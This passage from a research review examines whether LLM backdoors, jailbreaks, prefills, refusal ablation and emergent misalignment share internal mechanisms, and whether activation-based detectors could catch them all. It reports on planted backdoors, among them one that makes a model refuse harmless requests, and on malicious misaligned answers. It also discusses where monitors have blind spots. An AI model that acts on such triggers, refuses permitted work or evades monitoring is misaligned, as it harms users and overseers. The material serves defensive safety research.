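They kept the ten features with the largest changes, up or down. Five features appeared in the lists for at least two of the three backdoors.

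The team then steered the model with each of these five features. The tests included four backdoors that had not been used to select the features. One makes the model refuse harmless requests, one makes it give dangerous advice when the prompt names a certain country, and two make it mislabel the sentiment of a text. The team planted one of the sentiment backdoors by LoRA training and the other by editing the weights directly.

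In each cell of the table, the first percentage is the reduction in the backdoor's success when the team subtracted the feature from triggered prompts. The second is the percentage of clean prompts that produced the planted behaviour when the team added the feature. The team used the first three backdoors to select the features and held out the other four.

| Feature | Harmful answers | Fixed phrase | Password | Refusal | Country | Sentiment, LoRA | Sentiment, edited weights |
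|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3459 | 98 / 58 | 100 / 1 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 1 | 14 / 78 | 0 / 89 | 22 / 10 |
| F25828 | 89 / 2 | 97 / 98 | 0 / 3 | 100 / 39 | 81 / 0 | 0 / 71 | 5 / 13 |
| F33881 | 98 / 44 | 8 / 1 | 0 / 94 | 44 / 11 | 79 / 13 | 96 / 76 | 42 / 30 |
| F40485 | 16 / 68 | 3 / 36 | 0 / 100 | 68 / 5 | 8 / 14 | 4 / 91 | 7 / 26 |
| F59906 | 56 / 72 | 100 / 47 | 0 / 83 | 30 / 3 | 65 / 29 | 0 / 65 | 3 / 11 |

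No single feature works against every backdoor. F33881 came closest: subtracting it weakened all four held-out backdoors by 42% to 96%, but it had almost no effect on the fixed-phrase backdoor, one of the three used for selection. F25828 stopped the refusal backdoor completely but did nothing against the LoRA sentiment backdoor. These results look more like several partly overlapping mechanisms than a single one.

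The password backdoor is unusual because its trigger restores normal behaviour instead of disrupting it. Adding four of the five features overcame the lock on 83% to 100% of prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the features control whether the model complies, rather than representing harm.

The features transferred poorly to the weight-edited backdoor. The best one reduced the backdoor's success by 42% and induced the behaviour on 30% of clean prompts, compared with 96% and 76% for the LoRA version of the same behaviour. The planting method therefore seems to affect which internal mechanisms a backdoor uses, though this is only one example.

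The features also failed on a backdoor that depends on the meaning of the prompt. Qwen3-8B, trained to associate the year 2027 with Israeli content, favoured Israel when asked unrelated questions dated 2027. The five features did not respond strongly or control this bias reliably. Two other features did, and both were specific to Hebrew text and content related to Israel.

The second numbers in the table are weaker evidence than the first. All five features induced the LoRA sentiment behaviour on at least 65% of clean prompts, but subtracting four of them had almost no effect on it. The model had only two labels to choose from, so a strong disturbance could easily push it towards the planted one. Consistent with this, adding a direction computed from yes/no questions, such as whether the model is malicious, produced the planted label on 100% of clean prompts for both sentiment backdoors,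 while subtracting it reduced their success by less than 4%. The paper reports no steering with random features, which would show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen features.

### The missing control

The selection method compares an original model with a fine-tuned one, so it can pick up any change that fine-tuning causes. Mahmoud and colleagues don't describe a control with a harmless trigger, such as the same model trained with the same settings to answer in rhyme whenever a certain word appears. If the same five features also changed in that control, they would not be specific to malicious backdoors. This outcome is plausible if the features encode a switch between modes of behaviour, as the team suggests.

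Shared data could also explain part of the overlap. The password and fixed-phrase backdoors both used training examples from Alpaca, and the team searched for features in both by running the models on school maths problems. If this training affected both models' maths answers in the same way, a feature that responded to that effect would appear in both lists and count as shared. The successful interventions on held-out backdoors make it unlikely that all five features are such artefacts, but the control is still needed.

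Comparing triggered and clean prompts within one backdoored model partly avoids the problem, because both sets of activations come from the same weights. The best single features separated triggered from clean prompts with an average AUROC of 0.70 to 0.87, depending on the model, so these features carry some information about the trigger itself.

### Suppressing the features during training

If backdoors depend on these features, blocking the features during training should prevent the backdoors from forming. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen directions from the activations while the model trains. The table shows how often the backdoors worked afterwards in Qwen3-8B.

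| Backdoor | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 95% | 3% |
| Fixed phrase | 100% | 0% |
| Country | 89% | 2% |
| Sentiment | 100% | 9% |

The effect was similarly large in most of the other models, but refusal backdoors were harder to prevent. In Gemma-3-4B, the country backdoor barely weakened, from 32% to 29%.

These are the strongest results for a common dependence, since the method needs no knowledge of the trigger. But the team doesn't report removing random features during training, as Nadaf did in the experiments on emergent misalignment, so the intervention may simply have made it harder for the models to learn anything new. When removing the features from the Gemma models, the team also used a tenth of their usual learning rate. If ordinary fine-tuning kept the usual rate, the lower rate alone could have weakened the backdoors.

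The Gemma and Llama models kept their general ability, scoring about as well on MMLU as after ordinary fine-tuning. The scores for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B are uninformative, because both models scored about 25%, the level of guessing, after either kind of training.

### Backdoors with the same purpose

Evidence for sharing is better when two backdoors produce the same behaviour. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted pairs of backdoors in one model, all of which made it answer harmful requests. The triggers were nonsense words, writing styles and sentence structures. For each trigger, they calculated the average change it caused in the activation at the last token. In the middle and later layers, the changes for two triggers of the same kind had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 1.0, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds.

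Similar answers could produce similar activations, so the team compared the two backdoors with a jailbreak suffix found by a search algorithm, using 16 requests for which all three led to closely matching answers. The backdoors still resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix, which suggests that their similarity isn't only a result of what the model wrote.

Their causal test removed one backdoor to see whether another disappeared. They took a model with an unknown backdoor, planted a second "dummy" backdoor with a trigger they chose, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests that contained the dummy trigger. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then failed to refuse harmful requests that contained the unknown trigger.

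| Unknown trigger | No defence | Ordinary refusal training | Dummy backdoor planted and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

Ordinary refusal training, which used harmful requests without a trigger, was much less effective, so the benefit doesn't come just from practice at refusing. Results for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B were similar, and the method also worked on Qwen2.5 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

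Backdoors may share mechanisms as early as the step where the model detects a trigger. Before the team planted the dummy backdoor, the Llama model trained on the nonsense string already answered 33% of harmful requests containing a different nonsense word, compared with 5% of those without a trigger. It had evidently learned to respond partly to unusual words in general. Biblical style had a stronger effect. Llama, Qwen and Mistral models that had a different backdoor, and had never trained on biblical style as a trigger, failed to refuse 72% to 86% of harmful requests rewritten in that style. Some of these triggers may therefore work partly by disguising the request, as a jailbreak does.

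The transfer almost disappeared when the backdoors had different purposes. Removing a dummy backdoor that made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid" barely weakened a backdoor for harmful answers, even though both triggers were nonsense words. This is hard to reconcile with one mechanism for all backdoors. It fits better with backdoors for harmful answers sharing the stage that produces the behaviour, since they all have to prevent a refusal.

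The refusal direction is an obvious place where such backdoors could converge. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Plants the Trigger* that a trigger lowered the average projection on this direction in Llama-2-7B's last layer from 71.04 to 67.89. The projection fell in 95 of 100 matched pairs, but such a small change may not be what causes the harmful answers. Iwahana and colleagues didn't measure the refusal direction, so it is unclear whether the similar changes caused by their triggers lie along it.

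## What direct comparisons between routes show

Most experiments on shared mechanisms compare two examples of one route, such as two backdoors or two misaligned fine-tunes. A few apply the same intervention to several routes. The most thorough of these suggests that prefills, refusal ablation and harmful fine-tuning all rely on the same small set of weights to produce harmful answers, while emergent misalignment relies mostly on different weights.

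### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues looked for these weights in Llama-3.1-8B and in Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. They took harmful requests from a benchmark called AdvBench and had a jailbroken version of each model answer them. For each request and answer, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative log-probability that the original model gives to the answer, so a low loss means that the model is likely to write it. They then scored every weight $W_{ij}$ and averaged the scores over all the examples:

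$$I(W_{ij}) = W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

The second factor is the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as the weight increases. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I$. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.02 has a score of −0.01, and removing it would raise the loss by about 0.01. The weights with the most negative scores contribute most to harmful answers. Weights with positive scores make harmful answers less likely, so the team left them unchanged. An earlier version of the method ignored the sign and could not distinguish the two kinds.

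Some of the selected weights also matter for ordinary language. To protect these, the team scored all the weights again on everyday instructions from Alpaca, this time ignoring the sign, and took the top scorers off the list:

$$S = \{\text{top } q \text{ for harmful answers}\} \setminus \{\text{top } p \text{ for benign tasks}\}$$

The remaining weights made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The team pruned these weights, that is, set them to zero.

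### Several attacks, one set of weights

The team then attacked the pruned models with prefills, with refusal ablation, and with both at once. Here they ablated refusals by pruning the weights that produce them, rather than by removing a direction. The StrongREJECT classifier scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1, giving low scores to answers that complied without useful detail. The initial pruning lowered harmfulness under every attack in all three models.

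The size of the effect depended on the requests. On AdvBench, which also supplied the pruning data, the best settings lowered harmfulness under the combined attack by over 90% in all three models, while trivia accuracy fell by no more than ten percentage points. On 150 requests from another benchmark, Llama's harmfulness score under the same attack fell only from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned weights therefore matter for unfamiliar requests, but they don't account for all of the model's ability to answer them. The next-ranked weights also mattered, though consistently less, so the set has no sharp boundary.

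The same weights contributed to several kinds of harm. The team identified weights using requests from a single category, such as malware, after removing any that overlapped with the category they planned to test. Pruning these weights substantially reduced harmful answers in every other category, including hate speech and instructions for physical harm. For comparison, the team pruned the weights most important for answering trivia questions. This lowered factual accuracy and harmfulness at roughly the same rate, so the method can't isolate every ability.

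Two side effects complicate these results. Pruning made the models refuse more, and Llama's refusal rate under a prefill rose from 35% to about 60%. The combined attack is a better test because the team had already removed the refusal weights. But some pruned models responded to it with a single repeated letter or looping text, so part of the fall in harmfulness is due to incoherent output.

The shared weights also reveal little about how each attack gets past refusal, because pruning them disrupts a later stage, when the model writes the harmful answer. A search through the layers supports separating these two stages. Pruning the refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers worked as well as pruning them throughout the model. The harmful-response weights had to be pruned in half of Llama's layers, and in the Qwen models even half was not enough. This suggests that refusal depends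 on a small group of neighbouring layers, while writing harmful answers depends on many more.

### Recognising harm without producing it

The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. The table compares the pruned models with the originals. The team used a neutral or helpful opening for every test except trivia, because without one the pruned models refused nearly every request for an explanation.

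| Test | Llama-8B, original | Llama-8B, pruned | Qwen-14B, original | Qwen-14B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers, 0 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests labelled harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests labelled harmless | 98% | 68% | 100% | 88% |
| Quality of explanations, 1 to 5 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Trivia accuracy | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |

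Orgad and colleagues describe recognition and explanation as largely intact after pruning. That is fair for harmful requests, but the pruned Llama wrongly flagged nearly a third of harmless ones as harmful. The weights for producing, refusing, recognising and explaining harm hardly overlapped, with Jaccard indices below 0.033. Even an index of 0.01 would be far above chance for sets this small, so the sets are better described as largely separate than as unrelated.

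Pruning refusals affected recognition of harmful requests more than pruning harmful answers did, at least in Qwen. It reduced the share of harmful requests that Qwen labelled harmful from 99% to 63% or 18%, depending on the pruning method, while Llama's share stayed at 99%. One pruned Qwen model labelled a request to steal data from a government database harmful but gave the request's spelling mistakes as the reason. Kabir and Tiganj similarly found that refusal ablation weakened harm ratings in Qwen and barely changed them in Llama.

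### Safety training makes the weights easier to separate

The shared weights may come partly from safety training. The team repeated the pruning on models at different stages of training and recorded how far they could reduce harmfulness while losing at most ten percentage points of trivia accuracy. They tested the combined attack only on chat models.

| Model | Reduction under a prefill | Reduction under refusal ablation and a prefill |
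|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 57% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 95% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 97% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 96% | 97% |
| Mistral-7B, chat | 90% | 40% |
| OLMo-3-7B, base | 47% | – |
| OLMo-3-7B, after supervised training | 82% | 39% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after preference training | 98% | 94% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

The change is clearest in the OLMo models. After supervised training, pruning worked well against a prefill but poorly once refusals were removed, so pruning had mostly strengthened refusals. After preference training, pruning worked in both cases. Mistral, which had instruction training but no explicit safety training, resembled the OLMo model after supervised training.

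The Qwen base model is an exception, because pruning worked as well on it as on the chat version. The base model already refused 48% of harmful requests under a prefill, and Orgad and colleagues suspect that its pretraining data contained examples of safe behaviour. They caution that only a more controlled experiment could show whether preference training itself causes the change. Results in the Qwen chat models also depended on size: the team could not separate harmful answers from ordinary ability at 1.5 billion parameters, could do so only with a significant trade-off at 7 billion, and did best at 14 and 32 billion. Two routes might therefore share a compact set of weights in one model but not in a smaller or less thoroughly trained one.

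### What harmful fine-tuning restores

Unlike the other attacks, harmful fine-tuning can rebuild what pruning removed. Training the pruned models on 30 harmful examples restored part of their ability to give harmful answers. StrongREJECT sometimes overstated the recovery, so a language model also rated how useful each answer would be to a criminal, from 1 to 10. After fine-tuning and with a prefill, the unpruned models had a median rating of 9, while the pruned models received many more ratings between 1 and 4.

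The answers often differed in how detailed they were. When asked for a tool that writes fake business reviews, the unpruned Llama gave a specification with several features, while the pruned one gave a name and a one-line description. These answers still scored 0.95 and 0.81, respectively, on StrongREJECT.

The pruned weights are therefore necessary for harmful behaviour in a model as it stands, but further training can partly make up for their loss. Orgad and colleagues note that pruning can't show whether the weights are sufficient, so it remains unknown whether strengthening them would make a safe model harmful.

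### Different weights for emergent misalignment

If emergent misalignment used the same weights, pruning them before fine-tuning should prevent it. Orgad and colleagues tested this with three datasets of bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. To find weights specific to this kind of training, they also set aside 1,000 examples from each dataset and used the same signed score to identify the weights that most helped the original model write the bad advice. They pruned those weights, then fine-tuned the model on the remaining 5,000 examples.

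They counted an answer as emergently misaligned only if it was malicious, coherent and unrelated to the subject of the training data. The results differed sharply between the two kinds of pruning:

| Weights pruned before fine-tuning | Effect on emergent misalignment |
|---|---|
| Those for the same kind of bad advice | Substantial reduction |
| Those for another kind of bad advice | Comparable reduction in most cases |
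| Those for answering harmful requests | Occasional and much smaller reduction |
| Random weights of similar magnitude | No reduction |

In one example, Qwen-14B had been trained on bad medical advice. When a user wrote that she was fed up with her husband, the unpruned model suggested stealing from him to gain leverage, while the pruned model suggested couples therapy. Their answers scored 0.07 and 89.8, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean better alignment.

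Pruned and unpruned models gave the bad advice about equally often, even on the prompts used to find the weights, so pruning didn't work by preventing the models from learning it. The pruned weights seem to matter for how far the behaviour spreads. This result is easier to interpret than Nadaf's, where the model never learned even the narrow bad advice.

The weak effect of the harmful-response weights is the best evidence that harmful compliance and emergent misalignment have partly separate causes. The amount of pruning probably doesn't explain the weak effect, because for Llama the team used the same cut-offs to select weights for harmful requests, sports advice and financial advice.

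The format of the data might explain some of it. All three advice datasets contain harmless questions with bad answers, while AdvBench contains harmful requests. The weights that transferred between kinds of advice could therefore be specific to giving bad advice. Li and colleagues found that misalignment directions were much less similar when the data changed from advice to code. Orgad's team left out insecure code because training on it doesn't make ordinary Llama and Qwen chat models broadly misaligned, although it does have that effect on versions made for programming. Harmful requests rewritten in the style of the advice data would make a closer comparison.

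The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, attributes emergent misalignment to the concentration of harmful capabilities in a few weights and reports that pruning harm-generation weights "in a narrow domain" substantially reduces it. The weights that had this effect came from the bad-advice data. The later comparison with the weights for harmful requests counts against a single mechanism for emergent misalignment and compliance with harmful requests, and the team now describes the two as apparently distinct phenomena.

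### Compliant models and malicious models

Behavioural experiments on GPT-4o point to the same separation. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on insecure code with models trained to stop refusing harmful requests. The insecure-code models typically refused explicit harmful requests but gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of harmless questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The models trained to comply accepted harmful requests but did not become broadly misaligned.

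This contrast is hard to explain if both behaviours depend on a single underlying quantity, such as the overall strength of a model's safety training, because the model with less of it should have been both more compliant and more malicious. But the contrast doesn't show how much the behaviours share internally, since partly overlapping mechanisms could produce it as well as entirely separate ones.

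Others see emergent misalignment as a loss of restraint. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, an Alignment Forum post, reports fine-tuning GPT-4o on the same insecure code. It proposes that this training broke the controls added to the underlying text predictor, which then returned to its default behaviour. The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* also describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding safety alignment.

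In its simple form, this explanation predicts that insecure-code models will answer harmful requests and that models trained to comply will turn malicious. Betley and colleagues found neither. They also produced emergent misalignment in a base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had no safety training to lose. That result needs some caution. The base model answered every question with code, so they had to embed their questions in a programming task, where it is hard to tell insecure code from a malicious answer.

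A weaker version of the explanation is more plausible. Safety training may create several restraints, and different kinds of fine-tuning may remove different ones. This version fits OpenAI's finding that restoring features of the assistant persona suppresses emergent misalignment.

Broad misalignment can also arise from a prompt alone. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of harmful advice and then asked it 64 other questions. The rate of misaligned answers stayed below 1% when the advice appeared as documents to consult, and was about 30 percentage points higher when the same text appeared as earlier answers for the model to imitate. Asking the model to continue the documents' style raised the rate from 0% to 68%.

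Such a prompt leaves the weights unchanged, as a jailbreak does, but its effects spread to unrelated questions, as in emergent misalignment. The experiment measured only behaviour, and several other models showed no difference between the two presentations, so it is unclear whether the prompt activates the same internal mechanisms as harmful fine-tuning. Li and colleagues found different patterns after fine-tuning and after evil examples in the prompt, which gives some reason to doubt that it does.

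### Can one character explain three routes?

Su, Zhou and colleagues (January 2026) proposed a common cause for emergent misalignment, backdoors and some jailbreaks in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They suggest that fine-tuning can teach a model a "character", meaning a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way, which a trigger or suitable prompt can then activate.

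Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B were trained on answers to ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance. GPT-5 wrote the answers in the voice of an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating (confidently inventing facts) assistant. For example, when a user asks about ankle pain after cold showers, the evil assistant recommends letting it "fester and worsen".

Training on the evil answers left general knowledge almost unchanged but caused much more misalignment than training on incorrect advice, which had almost no effect on malice in these experiments. But this comparison doesn't isolate character as the cause of emergent misalignment. The evil answers are openly malicious, so a model that imitates them has less to generalise than one that becomes malicious after learning subtly wrong advice.

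For the backdoor, Su and colleagues used 500 evil answers to questions with a trigger, such as "persona: evil", and 500 good answers to the same questions without it. The evil character appeared strongly with the trigger and hardly at all without it. They made similar backdoors for the other two characters.

They then tested "persona-aligned" jailbreaks, which frame a harmful request to suit the character. The prompt for the evil character, for instance, describes a model that considers itself intellectually superior and free of ethical limits. The table shows how often the models gave usable harmful instructions in response. In the last column for each model, the prompts also contained the trigger.

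| Character | Llama, original | Llama, trained | Llama, backdoored | Qwen, original | Qwen, trained | Qwen, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 1% | 76% | 89% | 0% | 81% | 95% |
| Sycophantic | 0% | 56% | 58% | 0% | 45% | 44% |
| Hallucinating | 0% | 72% | 82% | 0% | 81% | 88% |

Without the trigger, the backdoored models refused 92% to 97% of harmful requests, so a general loss of refusals probably doesn't explain the backdoor results. It could still explain the results for the models trained without a trigger. The sycophantic and hallucinating characters aren't malicious, yet training on them also made the jailbreaks far more successful. Since even harmless fine-tuning can make a model refuse less often, a model trained on correct advice would be a better comparison than the original model.

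The team looked for a common internal cause by computing a persona vector, a direction in Qwen's activations associated with the evil character. They measured how strongly each model's answers activated it. Activation rose after evil training, when the trigger was present, and during successful persona-aligned jailbreaks. It stayed near its usual level when the model refused a direct harmful request.

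These measurements are consistent with a shared character, but the experiment's design largely produced it. The researchers taught the same evil style to both kinds of model, in one case tied to a trigger, and then wrote prompts to bring it out. Those prompts almost never worked on the original models, so the results don't show that ordinary jailbreaks work by activating an evil character. The results also don't show that backdoors trained on other kinds of data work this way.

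The vector could also reflect the text of the answer. The team averaged activations over the whole answer and compared successful attacks with failed ones, so harmful answers differed from refusals in content as well as in any underlying character. A useful control would be to measure the vector's activity while an untrained model gives harmful answers after a prefill. If the vector were just as active there, it would be tracking harmful text. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their internal evidence is correlational and don't present character as the only cause of misalignment.

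### Tested and untested pairs of routes

The six routes form 15 pairs. The table lists the strongest level of sharing tested for each pair, from similar activations up to shared weights. A test at a higher level can still show that two routes are separate.

| Pair or group of pairs | Strongest level tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, refusal ablation and harmful fine-tuning, each with the others | Weights | Pruning one set of weights weakens harmful answers under all three, though fine-tuning partly restores them (Orgad and colleagues) |
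| Emergent misalignment with each of those three | Weights | Mostly separate, since pruning the harmful-response weights reduces emergent misalignment only occasionally (Orgad and colleagues) |
| Jailbreak prompt and refusal ablation | Components | Suppressing eight attention heads that jailbreaks also quieten is enough to stop most refusals (Yin and colleagues) |
| Jailbreak prompt and backdoor | Direction that predicts the behaviour | One persona vector is active in both, after training on that character (Su and colleagues) |
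| Jailbreak prompt and emergent misalignment | Direction that predicts the behaviour | The same vector is active in both, with the same limitation (Su and colleagues) |
| Backdoor and emergent misalignment | Direction that predicts the behaviour | The same vector is active in both, with the same limitation (Su and colleagues) |
| Backdoor and refusal ablation | Direction that predicts the behaviour | A trigger slightly lowers the refusal signal (Zhang, Guan and colleagues) |
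| Jailbreak prompt and prefill | No test found | – |
| Jailbreak prompt and fine-tuning erosion | No test found | – |
| Backdoor and prefill | No test found | – |
| Backdoor and fine-tuning erosion | No test found | – |

Two routes can share a mechanism at one stage and differ at another. Refusal ablation and harmful fine-tuning both depend on the weights that produce harmful responses, but Kabir and Tiganj's repair worked after ablation and not after supervised fine-tuning. At the level of weights, the table also covers only harmful fine-tuning, and harmless fine-tuning may erode refusals differently.

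Backdoors are the largest gap in these comparisons. Researchers could start to fill it by planting a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, pruning the harmful-response weights found in the original model, and testing whether the trigger still works. If it does, the backdoor training has probably given the model another way to write harmful answers.

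## Whether one detector could catch every route

Even if backdoors work differently from prefills or fine-tuning erosion, a single monitor might still catch all three. A detector only needs a readable sign that a model is misbehaving, whatever the reason. The argument for one detector has four premises:

1. Every route puts the model into the same internal state.
2. A detector can read that state from the model's activations.
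3. The state is absent when people use the model for ordinary purposes.
4. The reading stays accurate when someone changes the model's weights.

If all four premises were true, one detector could catch every route with few false alarms. A shared mechanism would support the premise about a common state, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared detector.

Routes don't need to share an internal mechanism for one detector to catch them, because different causes can produce the same output. Suppose one model writes malware because of a prefill, and another writes the same malware because someone ablated its refusals. A detector that recognises malware in the answer catches both, even if the two models have nothing else in common.

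A shared mechanism is not sufficient for one detector to catch every route, because ordinary requests may use the same mechanism. The French trigger in the Gaperon models shares attention heads with ordinary French, so a monitor on those heads could flag anyone who writes in French. Weights shared by several routes are present on every input, and a monitor can use them only if they produce a distinctive activation. A route can also leave no sign in the signals a monitor reads, as with the route in the toy example that only raises the threshold for refusal.

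### What each kind of detector could see

Detectors differ in what they read, which determines the routes they could catch even if they made no errors.

| What the detector reads | Routes it could catch | Routes it would miss | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in the prompt | Any route that gets a plainly harmful request answered, including prefills | Emergent misalignment on harmless questions, and jailbreaks that disguise the request | Plain harmful requests, and harmless requests that resemble them |
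| Harm in the answer | All six, if the harm is recognisable | Harm in disguise, such as some harmful code, and subtly wrong advice | A few jailbreaks on small models |
| Trigger features | Backdoors | The other five | Several backdoors in six models |
| Misaligned persona | Emergent misalignment, and backdoors that plant a persona | Harmful compliance without malice | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, and models trained on particular characters |
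| Differences from an earlier version of the model | Backdoors, fine-tuning erosion, emergent misalignment, and refusal ablation by weight edits | Jailbreak prompts, prefills, and ablation that changes only activations | Backdoors and emergent misalignment in open-weight models |

Only a detector that reads the answer could cover all six routes. But if the harm is visible in the answer, an ordinary text classifier might find it without access to the model's internals. Reading activations is worthwhile if it takes less compute, gives an earlier warning or reveals something the text doesn't.

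### Harm in the prompt

A prefill comes after the prompt, so it cannot affect a harm probe that reads the prompt. Kwon points out that text classifiers such as Llama Guard already have this advantage when they check the prompt. How well such a monitor works therefore depends on how well it separates harmful from harmless requests.

Kwon's probe separated harmful requests from everyday instructions almost perfectly on the kind of data it was trained on, with an AUROC of 0.996. It flagged every harmful request and none of the everyday instructions. Kwon then tested it on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. There, its AUROC for separating unsafe from safe prompts fell to 0.79.

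The probe flagged only 12% of the harmless XSTest prompts, but it also responded less strongly to the unsafe ones than to its usual data. Training it on harmful requests from several sources made it more sensitive, but it then flagged 64% of the harmless prompts. The retrained probe seems to have given higher scores to alarming language in general.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, July 2026) used a harder test, built from 450 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair have the same topic and similar wording, but one asks for harmful help and the other for legitimate work. For example, one request might be to adapt malware for unauthorised use, and the other to analyse it during an authorised investigation. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them by hand.

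Schwarz fitted a difference-in-means probe to each of five models, using 100 harmful requests and 100 everyday instructions, and set the threshold so that about 95% of another 100 harmful requests scored above it. Schwarz then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to two tests. The broad test compared ordinary harmful requests with the harmless prompts from XSTest, and the matched test used the main set of 70 pairs.

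| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched test | Harmful requests caught, matched test | Harmless requests blocked, matched test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 99% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94% | 69% |

The same thresholds blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts. A low false-alarm rate on XSTest is therefore poor evidence that a probe will allow legitimate work on a dangerous subject. A detector can evidently do well on the broad test from vocabulary alone, since classifiers that used only words or short character strings also scored 0.976 to 0.987 on it, then fell to 0.535 to 0.567 on the matched test.

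The activation probes still gave the harmful request the higher score in 83% to 93% of pairs. This doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 5 and 4 in one pair, and 3 and 2 in another. The probe ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold low enough to flag the harmful request that scored 3 also flags the harmless one that scored 4.

Probes fitted to the same data in other ways blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

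The activations do contain the distinction that these probes missed. Classifiers that Schwarz trained on some of the matched pairs had an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on the rest, and 0.930 to 0.982 on two separate sets. But a classifier that used only words reached 0.955 after training on matched pairs, so much of the distinction was available in the text.

More varied training data helped even without matched pairs. Schwarz used about 3,000 requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories to fit probes that also corrected for how activations normally vary. The probes caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the main set and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other three sets, they caught 56% to 91% of the harmful requests and blocked 5% to 14% of the harmless ones. The varied harmless examples may explain why broader data helped more here than in Kwon's experiment, which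 added variety to the harmful requests.

### Harm in the answer

A probe applied to the answer can catch a jailbreak that hid the harm in the prompt, if the harm signal returns in the answer. In the experiments by Chua and colleagues, the signal returned for PAIR but stayed weak for CodeAttack. Refusals also score high on the harm direction, so a detector would have to be trained to distinguish harmful answers from both refusals and harmless answers.

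Emergent misalignment poses another difficulty. A proposal to rob a bank is recognisably harmful, but false advice about who can give blood looks like ordinary health advice. To detect the false advice, a monitor would need to identify the error or find some sign of intent to mislead in the model.

There is little evidence on how well such probes work. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) proposed a probe that reads the first few generated tokens and stops the answer if it detects a prefill. In November 2026, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's experimental results, including those for this probe, unsupported.

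Mitra's theoretical argument doesn't depend on those experiments. It concerns defences that intervene only when an activation at one layer looks different from those for harmless inputs. Such a defence must miss any attack whose activations look harmless at that layer, even if it checks every token. This is true almost by definition, so the practical question is how often attacks produce such activations.

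Some detectors need no labelled examples of harm. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons in open-weight models based on what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They could be useful when nobody has examples of a new attack, but the study tested them on harmful text in general and did not compare different routes.

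### Backdoors the detector has never seen

A backdoor monitor has to work on unknown triggers. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests. They trained a classifier to distinguish triggered from clean prompts using the ten sparse autoencoder features that this backdoor changed most. They applied the classifier to the other backdoors without retraining.

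They also replicated a probe from MacDiarmid and colleagues' 2024 study of "sleeper agents", models that behave normally if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and dangerously if it gives 2024. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the probe came from contrasting pairs of prompts that could be unrelated to the planted behaviour, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous. It detected the backdoor although its training data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

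The table gives the AUROC of each method on the 2026 backdoors. The last column is for a direction computed from the difference between the clean and backdoored models' weights.

| Model | Classifier trained on one backdoor | Sleeper-agent probe, two versions | Direction from weight differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.64 and 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.68 | 0.63 and 0.59 | 0.63 |
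| Qwen3-32B | 0.66 | 0.67 and 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.74 | 0.57 and 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.81 | 0.60 and 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.40 and 0.59 | 0.37 |

The sleeper-agent probe's scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, so the 2024 result does not extend to backdoors in general. That is understandable, because some of the newer backdoors make a model refuse to help or mislabel a text's sentiment, behaviours that have little to do with danger.

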